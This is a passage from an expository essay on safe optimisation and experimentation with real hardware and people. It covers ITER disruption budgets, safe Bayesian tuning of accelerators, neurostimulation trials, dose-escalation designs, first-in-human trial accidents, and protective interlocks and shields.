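Tokamak engineers most want to avoid a disruption, a sudden loss of control in which the plasma's energy goes into the machine. In the first phase, the thermal quench, the plasma loses its heat within milliseconds and can melt the surface of the wall. In the second, the current quench, the electric current dies away and its magnetic field exerts large forces on the structure. *Modelling of shattered pellet injection experiments on the ASDEX Upgrade tokamak* (2023) gives upper limits for ITER of 350 megajoules of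 thermal energy and 1,300 megajoules of magnetic energy, together roughly the energy in a full tank of petrol. A large share of this energy could reach the wall.

Disruptions are a normal part of running a tokamak. At JET, a large tokamak in Britain that closed in 2023, they ended about 3–4% of routine plasma runs, according to figures cited in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026), and a larger share under demanding conditions. Some disruptions melted parts of JET's beryllium wall. ITER has not yet had a plasma, so disruptions have not damaged it, but *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023) ranks them as the largest threat to its research programme.

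#### How an event uses up the allowance

ITER's planners do not expect to prevent every plasma disruption. *Plasma disruption management in ITER* (Lehnen, 2016) proposes a plan for the machine's early years that gives each disruption a "disruption budget consumption", a measure of how much of the machine's tolerance it uses up. The amount depends on the plasma's current and energy and on whether the protection system worked. The total budget depends on how many loads the components can take before they fail from fatigue, how much the magnetic forces strain the structure, and how much of the wall each disruption erodes.

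The accounting resembles Miner's rule for fatigue, with disruptions in place of load cycles. As an invented example, suppose a wall panel could survive 50 severe disruptions or 1,000 moderate ones. Each severe disruption uses 2% of the panel's life and each moderate one 0.1%, so 10 severe and 300 moderate disruptions use half of it. A simple count of 310 disruptions would not show that the 10 severe ones did 40% of the damage. The operators also need a separate total for each vulnerable component, because a disruption that barely marks the wall may still strain the structure behind it.

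Protection reduces the damage a disruption causes. When sensors detect one approaching, ITER will fire frozen pellets of hydrogen and neon towards the plasma at about 1,800 km/h and shatter them just before they enter. The fragments make the plasma radiate its energy over the whole wall instead of depositing it in a few places. They also control how quickly the current dies away.

In the 2016 plan, Lehnen set targets for operation at high current and energy. About 1% of plasma runs should end in a disruption, and the pellets should succeed in about 95% of thermal quenches and 99% of current quenches. In 10,000 runs, that would mean 100 disruptions, with about five unprotected thermal quenches and one unprotected current quench. If ITER had JET's disruption rate and the pellets succeeded as often, there would be 15 to 20 unprotected thermal quenches and three or four unprotected current quenches.

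#### Current figures

According to the more recent *ITER Disruption Mitigation System* (Jachmich, 2025), a disruption uses none of the allowance if the pellets reduce both the heat and the forces to Category I, the class of loads that engineers expect in routine operation. To achieve this, the system must limit the heat that flows directly to the wall during the thermal quench to 20 megajoules and make the current decay over 50 to 150 milliseconds. Operators still lose time because the experiment ends early.

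The consequences of a failed protection attempt depend on the current. According to Jachmich, the magnetic forces require protection from 8–9 MA. The heat of the current quench starts to melt the wall only above 11–12 MA. An unprotected disruption is therefore mainly a structural problem at 10 MA, but at 15 MA it also threatens to melt the wall.

These limits assume a tungsten wall. ITER's original design used beryllium, which melts at a much lower temperature, and the project decided to replace it in a revision that began in 2023. In *3D modelling of thermal loads during unmitigated vertical displacement events*, Artola, Redl and colleagues (2026) simulated disruptions in which the plasma drifts up or down into the wall without any protection, and found that the tungsten wall could withstand them. Their method also estimates how much of the allowance such a disruption would use in a given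 operating scenario. The result is encouraging, but it comes from simulation, and ITER has not yet operated.

A disruption can also produce a beam of runaway electrons, which can strike a small area of wall at nearly the speed of light. ITER's permanent wall will be water-cooled, and a beam that burns through to the water could flood the vessel and stop work for a long time. ITER will therefore begin with a temporary wall that has no water channels. Pitts, Rizzi and colleagues explain in *Plasma-wall interaction impact of the ITER re-baseline* that this lets operators learn to handle disruptions without endangering the complex water-cooled panels.

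Loarte, Pitts and colleagues (2025) describe a plan whose first research phase includes reaching the full 15 MA and commissioning the protection system. The system will have 27 injectors, and Jachmich expects the first injection into a plasma in 2034. The operators will therefore make many of their early mistakes on a part they already intend to replace.

### Particle accelerators

Accelerator operators constantly tune dozens of magnets and other components to improve the beam, and a poor setting can send part of it into the surrounding equipment. Detectors along the machine measure these beam losses, and automatic systems can switch off the beam if a reading is too high.

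In October 2004, engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, were testing the transfer of an intense proton beam out of one of its accelerators when a magnet's power supply failed. About 2.5 megajoules of beam hit the wall of a vacuum pipe and cut it open over a length of about 25 cm. CERN had to replace the magnet around the pipe, which was expensive but possible.

SwissFEL, an X-ray laser at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, sends a beam of electrons past long rows of permanent magnets, whose fields make the electrons emit X-rays. Electrons that stray from the beam gradually weaken the magnets. An operator who lets many electrons stray for a few minutes may shorten the magnets' useful life without seeing any immediate change.

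In *Bayesian Optimisation for Fast and Safe Parameter Tuning of SwissFEL*, Kirschner, Nonnenmacher and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm to increase the SwissFEL laser's output while observing safety constraints. They tuned up to 40 parameters at once, far more than in most hardware studies. To keep the calculation manageable, the algorithm split the search into a series of smaller problems. It settled on a result in about 30 minutes and fewer than 2,000 steps.

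In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints Using Bayesian Optimization* (2022), Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues tuned SwissFEL and the high-intensity proton accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute, adjusting up to 16 parameters under as many as 224 constraints. They also limited how far the algorithm could change the settings in a single step, because a sudden jump between two safe settings can be unsafe.

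Unlike the G650 team, the accelerator operators in these experiments knew the safety threshold h exactly, because operators choose the alarm level for each detector. They could not predict precisely how a new combination of magnet settings would change the losses, so more cautious steps would have helped them directly. The G650 team had a good measurement of its angle of attack but compared it with the wrong threshold. It could have taken small steps and still believed that it was safe at 12°.

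Accelerator constraints usually also leave some margin for error. If operators set the alarm well below the level that causes damage, they lose only some beam time restarting after a brief violation. Violating one of the 224 constraints therefore does not necessarily destroy the machine. The CERN accident shows that the loss Kirschner and colleagues were guarding against can happen, but their own tuning succeeded without damage.

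### Robots

A robot that learns by trial and error falls over, strikes objects and repeats the same movement thousands of times. Researchers have long treated repairs as part of the cost of these experiments. Kober, Bagnell and Peters note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (2013) that robots are expensive, wear out and need careful maintenance, and that a repair can involve a long wait.

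In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2024) trained small humanoid robots in simulation to walk, kick and get up after a fall, then ran the learned behaviour on real robots. Fast walking and hard kicks put so much stress on the knees that gears broke.

The simulated robots had been trained to maximise a score for playing well, which did not account for the strength of the gears. The team added a penalty for knee loads above 5 newton-metres and trained the robots again. The penalty discouraged damaging movements but did not forbid them, because a powerful kick could still earn more points than it lost. In safe optimisation terms, the researchers had made a safety constraint part of the objective. That was reasonable because they could replace a broken gear, but it would be a poor way to protect something irreplaceable.

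Gradual wear is more common than sudden breakage. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) collected more than 800,000 grasp attempts over two months, using up to 14 robot arms. The grippers wore unevenly, so nominally identical robots ended up with slightly different grippers. This helped in one respect, because the method had to learn to cope with the variation. But for someone tuning a single robot, early results would no longer describe the machine accurately once it had worn.

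Breakage rates are much harder to find than descriptions of breakages. A useful rate needs the number of trials or hours of operation as well as the number of broken parts, and it should separate breakages during learning from those in later demonstrations. Without these figures, nobody can say whether one learning method damages a robot less than another, or how many spare parts a laboratory should buy.

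A report of no damage is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If n independent trials with the same risk produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about

3/n

with 95% confidence. A study that completes 30 trials without breaking anything is therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 10% per trial. To show that the risk is below 1%, the researchers would need about 300 trials without a failure, more than many laboratories can afford.

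### Has an optimisation algorithm destroyed a machine?

There are few published cases of an optimisation algorithm destroying real equipment through a setting it chose. The G650 team searched by trial and error, but people chose every step. At CERN the immediate cause was a failed power supply. The football robots come closer, because they broke gears while carrying out behaviour that an algorithm had learned, but the algorithm was not choosing trials on the real robots at the time.

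The algorithms are not the most likely reason for this good record. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examined a popular family of methods that are meant to try only safe settings. As far as the researchers know, every earlier implementation had set β, the degree of caution, by rule of thumb instead of calculating it. In numerical experiments, this shortcut led to safety violations even on fairly easy problems.

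Using the proper calculation does not fully solve the problem, because it requires an upper limit on a measure of the unknown function's complexity. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive that limit from ordinary engineering knowledge, and when they supplied one that was too low, the method again made unsafe choices. These violations happened only on a computer, but they suggest that the same methods sometimes cross safety limits on real machines.

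Precautions outside the algorithm could explain why violations cause so little damage. Besides limiting the settings and standing ready to stop a trial, engineers can choose equipment that is hard to damage. A researcher is more likely to try an unproven method on a sturdy laboratory robot than on the only prototype of an aircraft. A violation may make the robot fall or shut down automatically without permanent harm.

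Unreported damage could produce the same record. A paper on a new method normally presents the experiments that worked, and a laboratory may consider a broken gear too routine to mention. Companies have even less reason to publish their failures. Stenger and colleagues describe the practical impact of Bayesian optimisation as mostly unseen, and mention that Google's internal optimisation service has handled more than 70 million problems. Most of those probably involved software rather than machinery, but the contrast with 110 published hardware studies shows how little of the total use appears in research papers.

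Serious violations of a safety constraint can stay hidden, as two stalls did during testing of the Gulfstream G650. Gulfstream did not recognise them as stalls until after a later test ended in a crash. If that test had gone slightly better, the public would probably never have heard of the earlier stalls, and a count of published losses would have shown no failures in the test programme.

Both explanations are probably partly true, but the published record does not show how much each contributes. It also gives no reason to conclude that automated tuning is safe on equipment without independent protection. Researchers could make the record much more informative by reporting the number of trials and every repair and violation, including violations that caused no damage.

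## When people can be hurt

People can't be replaced from a stock of spares as drill bits can, and the person injured is often not the one who gains. When Gulfstream wanted a shorter take-off run, its test crew bore the risk. A healthy volunteer in a drug trial takes a risk for a fee, while future patients get the medical benefit and the manufacturer gets the profit. An owner who risks their own machine can weigh the expected gain against the expected loss because both are theirs, but one person's gain, however large, does not undo another person's injury.

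Consent also limits which trials an experimenter may make. Under the Nuremberg Code of 1947, participants must agree voluntarily, understand the foreseeable risks and be free to stop. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki adds that the search for knowledge never takes precedence over the interests of the participant. An experimenter therefore may not try even a harmless setting if the participant has not agreed to it. When an algorithm does the tuning, nobody knows in advance which settings it will pick, so participants must consent to the whole range it can choose from.

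### Stimulating an injured spinal cord

Surgeons can implant an array of electrodes over the spinal cord of a paralysed person. Pulses of current from the array make muscles contract and, with training, help some patients stand or move voluntarily. Someone has to choose which electrodes carry the current, how strong it is and how fast it pulses.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) used this problem to test SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries only settings it infers to be safe. The data came from rats with spinal cord injuries. People sometimes cite the work as a study of patients, which is understandable because the introduction refers to patients and the rats appear only in the description of the experiment. Kim and colleagues describe the animals correctly and give the study as an example of a failure budget of zero.

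The rat data covered 351 stimulations with 126 electrode arrangements. Sui and colleagues fitted their statistical model to these recordings and compared three algorithms over 300 rounds. The algorithm with no safety rule soon picked unsafe arrangements. SafeOpt and a simpler cautious method explored a large part of the reachable safe settings. The team called the results a step towards using such algorithms "live".

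An arrangement counted as unsafe if the leg muscles responded too weakly. The reasoning was that bad arrangements set back rehabilitation and are often painful, but a weak response is not an injury, and a violent contraction would score well by this measure. The experiment therefore tested whether an algorithm can stay above a threshold, and is poor evidence about whether it can avoid injuring people. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano et al., 2024) cites the original paper for the statement that unsafe settings can aggravate spinal cord injuries, which is a stronger claim than that paper makes.

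Three years later, *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) reported a ten-week human study that aimed to improve one tetraplegic patient's grip. A new algorithm, StageOpt, chose patterns for a 32-channel electrode. It first expanded the set of patterns it inferred to be safe, then searched that set for the best one. For each pattern, the team exhaustively searched a narrow range of pulse frequencies and strengths.

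The patient went through 564 trials, and the algorithm chose no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 rounds. After about 400, its patterns clearly did better than the best one the physician had chosen.

If the trials had been independent and equally risky, 564 without a failure would put the risk below about 0.5% per trial. That figure applies to one patient, and the next may have a different injury and anatomy. Sui and colleagues also point out that their method assumes the patient's response does not improve over time. Ten weeks of therapy may well have changed that response, so part of the late gain could be recovery or practice. The review *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery* notes that the landmark human tests of self-adjusting stimulators also involved one to three people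 each, and that nobody can separate the stimulators' effect from that of months of rehabilitation.

### A month of automated trials

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) tuned a 16-contact implant in a paraplegic patient. They wanted to activate one muscle at a time without disturbing its neighbours. The patient sat in a wheelchair while therapists supervised. Each trial delivered current for 0.8 seconds, sensors recorded the response of eight muscle groups, and the patient and therapists scored the setting for safety.

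The team began with 132 trials of settings that therapists commonly use. Over one month it ran 504 more. The algorithm chose the settings for 441 of these, and a therapist chose the rest. Control improved for seven of the eight muscle groups. Three of the algorithm's choices (0.7%) were unsafe, causing large leg movements but no pain or physical damage.

The algorithm's own safety test probably contributed little to this low rate. Wei and colleagues used the upper bound, μ + βσ with β = 2, instead of the cautious lower bound, so a setting could pass even if its chance of being safe under the model was only about 2%. They chose this optimistic test because cautious methods hardly make progress when there are many parameters. On artificial problems with 1,000 parameters, about 19% of the settings their method tried were unsafe.

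In the clinic, the team allowed only combinations of contacts that fitted existing clinical knowledge, and the algorithm searched close to the best safe setting found so far. Wei and colleagues warn that their method may make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem. The trial therefore supports automated search only within limits that clinicians have already set.

### Stimulating the brain

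In deep brain stimulation, an implant sends current through electrodes in the brain to suppress tremor. Finding a good setting takes repeated visits to a specialist, and newer electrodes add more settings to search. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a systematic review, estimates that the latest designs have between 10¹⁰ and 10³⁰ possible configurations.

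*Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of an automated system on 15 people, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. A smartwatch measured the tremor, the patient reported side effects such as tingling or muscle contractions, and the algorithm adjusted the implant's settings for the next trial. For ten of the patients, a clinician first fixed the highest safe voltage for each electrode contact. In a later phase with seven patients, including two of the first ten, the algorithm had to find that limit itself.

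The voltage limit started at 1 volt on each of four contacts. If the patient felt nothing on a contact, the algorithm could raise the limit there by up to 1 volt at a time. After a mild side effect, the largest increase was 0.5 volts, and after a moderate or severe one, the limit stayed the same. No setting could exceed 5 volts, and staff could shut off the current quickly.

The algorithm needed to try an average of 17.7 settings when it looked for the limits itself and 15.1 when a clinician supplied them. An earlier system that searched a fixed grid needed 25.2, though in different patients. The algorithm's settings controlled tremor about as well as those clinicians had previously worked out. Of the seven patients in the later phase, three preferred the automated setting, one preferred the clinical setting and three had no preference. Sarikhani and colleagues call the system safe but do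 not report the number of severe side effects, so readers cannot tell how often the algorithm exceeded a limit while searching for it.

According to *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, slightly too much current in the wrong place is enough to start a seizure, and patients differ in how much they tolerate. In the paper's simulations, standard Bayesian optimisation performed poorly when the treatment had a small effect, which is usual in neurology and psychiatry. It also spent too many trials at the edges of the permitted range, which include the maximum current when current is the setting being tuned.

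A safe setting can also become unsafe when the patient moves. Movement changes the distance between a spinal implant and the cord, so the same current can become too strong. *Early outcomes with a flexible ECAP based closed loop* describes a stimulator that measures the nerves' response and adjusts the current accordingly. Surgeons implanted it in 60 people, and 25 of the 28 in the main analysis reported less overstimulation after a month than with a fixed current. The device corrects a chosen setting and does not search for a new one, but movement affects searches too, because a setting that is safe when tested on a seated patient may not be safe when the patient lies down.

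### Doses that will harm someone

Uchida and colleagues write that medical applications usually prohibit unsafe trials. Early cancer trials are a large exception, because their designers expect some patients to suffer serious side effects. The participants typically have advanced cancer and few other treatments left. Doctors have traditionally assumed that a higher dose works better against the tumour, so they look for the highest dose patients can tolerate.

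Before the trial, the team defines a dose-limiting toxicity, meaning a side effect serious enough to count against raising the dose, such as a dangerous fall in blood cells. The most familiar way to raise the dose is the 3+3 rule:

1. Three patients receive the lowest dose, and the team watches them for a set period, often three or four weeks.
2. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients receive the next dose up.
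3. If one has, three more patients receive the same dose. The team moves up only if none of these three has a toxicity.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have a toxicity, the team stops raising the dose.
5. The team recommends the highest dose at which no more than one patient in six had a toxicity, treating extra patients at that dose if it has seen only three.

If a dose causes a toxicity in a proportion p of patients, the chance that the rule moves past it is

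(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵.

The first term covers no toxicities among three patients, and the second covers one among the first three and none among the next three. The chance of going beyond the dose is 71% for p = 20% and 49% for p = 30%. It is still 17% for p = 50%, so about one trial in six would go beyond a dose that seriously harms half the people who take it.

#### Choosing a target

The continual reassessment method, which John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher introduced in 1990, requires the team to state how much harm it is prepared to accept, which the 3+3 rule does not. The team sets a target toxicity rate, often between 20% and 33%, and describes in a statistical model how toxicity might rise with dose. After each patient or group, it updates the model with all the results so far and gives the next patients the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to the target.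 Most current versions start at the lowest dose and do not allow the team to skip a dose level.

Suppose a new drug has four possible doses, the target is 25%, and the team initially considers three descriptions of the drug equally likely.

| Possible drug | 10 mg | 20 mg | 40 mg | 60 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Moderate | 5% | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| Mild | 1% | 3% | 8% | 20% |

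Three patients take 10 mg and none has a toxicity. A harsh drug would give this result 51% of the time (0.8³), a moderate one 86% and a mild one 97%. The probability that the drug is harsh therefore falls from 33% to 22%, and the other two rise to 37% and 41%. Averaging the three possible toxicity rates at 40 mg, weighted by these probabilities, gives an estimate of about 23%. This is closer to the target than the estimate for any other dose, but the team is not allowed to skip 20 mg.

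The whole escalation might run as follows:

| Patients | Dose | Toxicities | 3+3 rule | New estimates at 40 and 60 mg | Reassessment method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 10 mg | 0 | Go to 20 mg | 23%, 39% | Go to 20 mg |
| 4–6 | 20 mg | 0 | Go to 40 mg | 18%, 33% | Go to 40 mg |
| 7–9 | 40 mg | 1 | Repeat 40 mg | 21%, 38% | Repeat 40 mg |
| 10–12 | 40 mg | 0 | Go to 60 mg | 16%, 32% | Go to 60 mg |
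| 13–15 | 60 mg | 2 | Stop, recommend 40 mg | 22%, 40% | Return to 40 mg |

Both methods arrive at 40 mg, after three of the fifteen patients have had a serious side effect. They would choose different doses if one of patients 10 to 12 had also had one. With serious side effects in two of six patients at 40 mg, the 3+3 rule would lower the dose to 20 mg, while the reassessment method would estimate the rate at 40 mg as 24%, almost exactly the target, and stay at that dose.

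Staying is better only if one of the three descriptions is roughly right. In simulations, the reassessment method generally finds the target dose more often than the 3+3 rule does, but many teams have kept the 3+3 rule because they can apply it without a statistician. The target also makes the expected harm to patients explicit. If the team treats another 20 patients at a dose with a 25% rate of serious harm, it should expect to seriously harm about five of them.

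### Six people before the first result

Trials in healthy volunteers have no such allowance, because the participants have no illness for the drug to treat. On 13 March 2006, a clinic at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave people the antibody TGN1412 for the first time. Its developer, the German company TeGenero, hoped it would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Eight healthy men took part, six receiving the drug and two a placebo. The dose, relative to body weight, was one five-hundredth of an amount that had caused monkeys no apparent harm.

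Staff began a new infusion about every ten minutes. Roughly an hour after receiving the drug, the men developed severe headaches, pain and nausea. Their immune systems were releasing huge quantities of inflammatory proteins, and their organs began to fail. All six needed intensive care and survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

If a reaction takes D minutes to appear and staff treat a new person every G minutes, about D/G people receive the drug before anyone sees the first result. With a delay of 60 minutes and a gap of 10, that is six people. An experimenter who intends to stop at the first failure can still cause several if the trials overlap.

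Later that year, Gordon Duff's expert group for the British government recommended giving a new high-risk drug to one person first and waiting long enough to see a reaction before treating anyone else. A day's wait at Northwick Park would probably have limited the injuries to one man. The European Medicines Agency included staggered dosing in its guidance in 2007. Duff's group also wanted teams to consider the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans, instead of relying on the largest dose that was harmless in animals. A later trial of the same antibody started at a thousandth of the 2006 dose, and its volunteers had no comparable reaction.

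Staggering doses between volunteers protects the later ones only when harm appears within the gap. In Rennes, France, in January 2016, volunteers were taking daily doses of the experimental drug BIA 10-2474. One man in the group on the highest repeated dose fell ill on the fifth day and went to hospital that evening. The next morning, the clinic gave the other five their next dose. The first man died, and most of the others developed neurological symptoms. The European Medicines Agency revised its guidance in 2017 to give more attention to repeated doses.

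### Whether harm can have a price

Designers of these systems disagree about whether an optimiser may trade harm to a person against performance. Some want a fixed limit. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025) applies such limits in a method for stress-testing the software that drives visual implants. The method sets bounds on the frequency, duration and strength of the pulses, and counts any output that breaks one of them as a potential safety risk, whatever the implant's task.

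The case for a fixed limit rests on consent and on who bears the loss. Participants consent only to the risk described to them, not to a higher risk if the results turn out to be valuable. If harm can be traded against benefit, a large enough benefit can outweigh it, and that benefit may go to someone other than the person harmed.

The other camp replies that no programme achieves zero risk, so the people running one should be honest about the probability of harm they accept. Even StageOpt's safety guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ, where the experimenter chooses δ but cannot set it to zero. The stated probability also has to cover the whole series of trials, because a one-in-a-thousand risk of injury per trial becomes a 43% chance of at least one injury over 564 independent trials. Experts who set a fixed limit, such as a maximum current, have also judged how much risk is tolerable,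 though they may not have written it down.

Governments routinely put a price on risk. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it decides which safety measures are worth paying for. This figure applies to removing small risks from many people, at $13 for each person spared a one-in-a-million chance of death, and does not set a price for the life of an identified volunteer.

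Sarikhani and colleagues combined a penalty for side effects with a limit on how far the voltage could rise. Their algorithm scored each setting by the change in tremor, with a maximum improvement of 4 points, and subtracted 1 point for a mild side effect, 4 for a moderate one and 5 for a severe one. A setting that reduced tremor by 3 points with mild tingling therefore scored the same as one that reduced it by 2 points with none. No improvement could outweigh a severe side effect, so the system would never recommend a setting that caused one. But the algorithm could apply the penalty only after the patient had felt the effect, so the later phase also needed the voltage limit to avoid causing severe effects during the search.

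In that study, the person who felt the tingling also had the benefit of a steadier hand, so they could say whether the trade was worthwhile. The high target rates in cancer trials can be defended in a similar way, although the chance of benefit is often small. This defence doesn't apply to the men at Northwick Park, who had nothing medical to gain. Weighing harm against benefit is reasonable when participants can feel the harm, judge it and reverse it by switching off the current. For permanent injury, and wherever the benefit goes to others, there is a stronger case for a fixed limit on the probability of harm, which the team states before anyone consents and does not raise in response to promising early results.

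Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of death above about one in a thousand per year as intolerable for almost any worker, whatever the benefit. Below that limit, an employer must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

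## Protective measures that make a violation survivable

Many violations do lasting damage only if they continue for long enough or go far enough past the limit. Engineers can therefore let an optimiser violate a constraint, provided that a separate safeguard stops each violation before it does such damage. On the four-step scale of loss, a good protective measure reduces the loss from a destroyed machine to a trial that the experimenter only has to restart.

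### Interlocks and emergency stops

An interlock is an automatic device that stops a machine when a sensor reading crosses a set limit. With an emergency stop, a person does the same by pressing a button. Either one prevents damage only if

detection time + stopping time < time to damage.

A person is often too slow to stop a machine in time. If an operator takes one second to notice a fault and press the stop button, a robot arm moving at 1 metre per second travels a metre before it begins to brake.

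CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring 27 km around, has far less time to spare. *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016) puts the energy of each of its two beams at 360 megajoules, about 140 times the energy that cut open a vacuum pipe at CERN in 2004. Schmidt notes in *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (2016) that a single accident damaging vital parts could stop such a machine for years.

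The LHC has about 3,600 detectors for stray particles, and the fastest reading takes 40 microseconds, according to *Machine Protection* (2016). The stop signal then travels to the extraction system, which waits for a gap in the beam before steering it out of the ring. These steps can take another 270 microseconds, or three turns of the beam, so the full response can take about 310 microseconds. That is fast enough if a fault needs 1,000 microseconds to cause damage after the first detectable loss, but too slow if it needs only 200.

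Engineers handle such fast faults in two ways. The first is to detect the cause earlier. Sakharov explains in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) that a failing power supply can be detected several turns before the beam starts to hit anything. The second is to place blocks of tough material close to the beam, where stray particles hit them before reaching delicate magnets. These blocks work without waiting for a fault to be detected, but Sakharov warns that the standard ones cannot absorb every possible full-beam accident.

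The response time also determines how far inside the damage limit the interlock has to act:

trip level ≤ damage level − (fastest rate of rise × response time).

Suppose a bearing fails at 120 °C, its temperature can rise by 2 °C per second, and the machine takes 5 seconds to detect the problem and stop. The interlock has to trip at 110 °C or below. If the temperature rises by 4 °C per second instead, a bearing that trips the interlock at 110 °C reaches 130 °C and fails. The assumed damage level also has to be right, and it was wrong for the G650's stall warning.

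A low trip level protects against such errors but causes false stops, which interrupt harmless trials. *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (2023) gives both the time lost to interlock trips and the risk of damage as reasons for constraining the search. In Kirschner and colleagues' 2022 tests on the proton accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute, two algorithms without a safety rule tripped the interlock, at steps 12 and 19. These trials were crashes because each trip stopped the beam before the machine recorded the measurement.

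The team gave the optimiser a lower warning limit wherever the machine had one, to make trips rarer. Two algorithms crossed a warning limit at some steps without stopping the beam. When this happens, the experimenter keeps the reading, which helps the search more than a crash would.

Interlocks can also fail. A detector that has silently stopped working can give the same reading as a working detector on a healthy machine, so the LHC tests its detectors and removes permission to run if a required one fails. A more basic problem is that engineers design protection for the worst accident they have imagined. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the LHC released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov reports that the flow was well above the worst case in the earlier risk analysis.

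### A layer between the optimiser and the hardware

A protection layer checks each command before the machine carries it out, whereas an interlock reacts after a reading has passed its limit. Wahby and Hamann (2015), in *On the Tradeoff Between Hardware Protection and Optimization Success*, describe a layer that compares a robot's motor commands with its sensor readings and stops the robot if a command looks too risky. Capping the robot's acceleration is simpler, but may also rule out some of the best solutions.

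Such a layer depends on good sensors. Wahby and Hamann's own robot, a small Lego car that learned to park, had four ultrasonic distance sensors. Each covered 15°, so together they covered only a sixth of the full circle. When a sensor faced a smooth wall at a shallow angle, it often greatly overestimated the distance, and a layer using that reading would let the car drive into the wall. A large safety margin would not solve this, because the car has to get close to walls to park.

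Wahby and Hamann instead subtracted points for collisions. In simulation, heavier penalties led to fewer collisions, but penalties above 1 point also made the final parking worse. With penalties of 1 point or less, the car still hit something more than 400 times in a search of about 1,800 attempts. Unlike a penalty, a protection layer can block a particular dangerous command.

### A backup controller

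Stopping is not always safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a chemical reactor may need more cooling after a fault. In these cases, a backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. It has to act while the system can still reach that state, which is the returnability condition again.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, tested a system of this kind, called a shield. When a learning program proposes an action, the shield uses a mathematical model of the machine to check whether the backup could still keep the machine safe after that action. If not, the shield uses the backup's action instead.

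One of their test problems is a simulated train that must stop before a fixed point. Every second the program chooses to accelerate or brake, and the backup is full braking. On level track, the shield allows acceleration only if the train could speed up for one more interval and still stop in time:

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ distance left.

Here v is the speed, T the time between decisions, A the acceleration and B the braking rate. At 30 metres per second, with A and B both 4 metres per second squared and T one second, the train needs 30 + 2 + 144.5 = 176.5 metres.

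The difficulty is the track's unknown slope, which can change the train's acceleration by up to 2.5 metres per second squared in either direction. A shield that always assumes the worst slope requires about 477 metres before it allows the same acceleration. Feng and colleagues' adaptive shield estimates the slope from measurements during the journey and relaxes the requirement as the estimate improves.

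#### The safety budget

The measurements are noisy, so every new estimate has some chance of being wrong. Feng and colleagues give the shield a "safety budget", which is the total probability of failure that the designer will tolerate. Each estimate uses up part of the budget equal to its chance of error. Once the budget runs out, the shield stops relaxing its limits but continues to protect the train. Unlike the failure budget B, which counts failures that have happened, the safety budget can run out without a single crash.

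The program has to choose which measurements to combine before it has access to their values, because discarding unfavourable ones would make the calculation misleading.

Feng and colleagues trained the program with several budgets. The results below are averages of three runs for the version with the noisiest sensors. A higher score means a faster journey with fewer failures.

| Safety budget per journey | Crashes during training | Score after training |
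|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 124 | 10.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 9.4 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0 | 9.1 |
| 1 in a billion | 0 | 8.6 |
| No shield | 94 | 9.5 |
| Shield that always assumes the worst slope | 0 | 5.8 |

Training lasted 400,000 steps and each journey took at most 100, so there were at least 4,000 journeys. Limiting the crash risk to 1 in 10 per journey therefore allows at least 400 crashes during training, and the 124 observed are within the guarantee. The loosest shield gave no visible protection. There were more crashes with it than without a shield, although the difference is within the variation between runs. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, there were no crashes and little loss of performance.

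Loosening the budget did not always cause crashes. In a simulated task of avoiding another aircraft, the shielded program did not crash at any of the five budgets tested, while the program without a shield crashed 987 times.

A shield can also be too cautious to be useful. In another test, a robot had to find a bridge in the dark and cross a river. The non-adaptive shield never let it cross, because the robot could never be certain enough of the bridge's position. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

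These tests were all simulations in which the shield's assumptions held. On a real train, the calculation would fail if wear had made the brakes weaker than modelled. The experimenter therefore has to check the backup and its model as carefully as the machine they protect.

### Simulation before hardware

A crash in a simulation wastes only computing time. Wahby and Hamann ran 400 simulated searches, with about 720,000 parking attempts in total, while each of their first two experiments on the real robot had 1,500 attempts. Simulation also lets engineers reject many dangerous settings before they risk any equipment.

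The weakness of this approach is that simulated behaviour differs from real behaviour, a difference roboticists call the reality gap. Friction and inertia are especially hard to simulate. Kirschner and colleagues found that accelerator models are typically too inaccurate for tuning in advance, because the machines have errors that change over time.

Some errors come from leaving out how a machine breaks, as happened with the football robots' knee gears. A more realistic picture of the pitch would not have revealed the danger to the gears.

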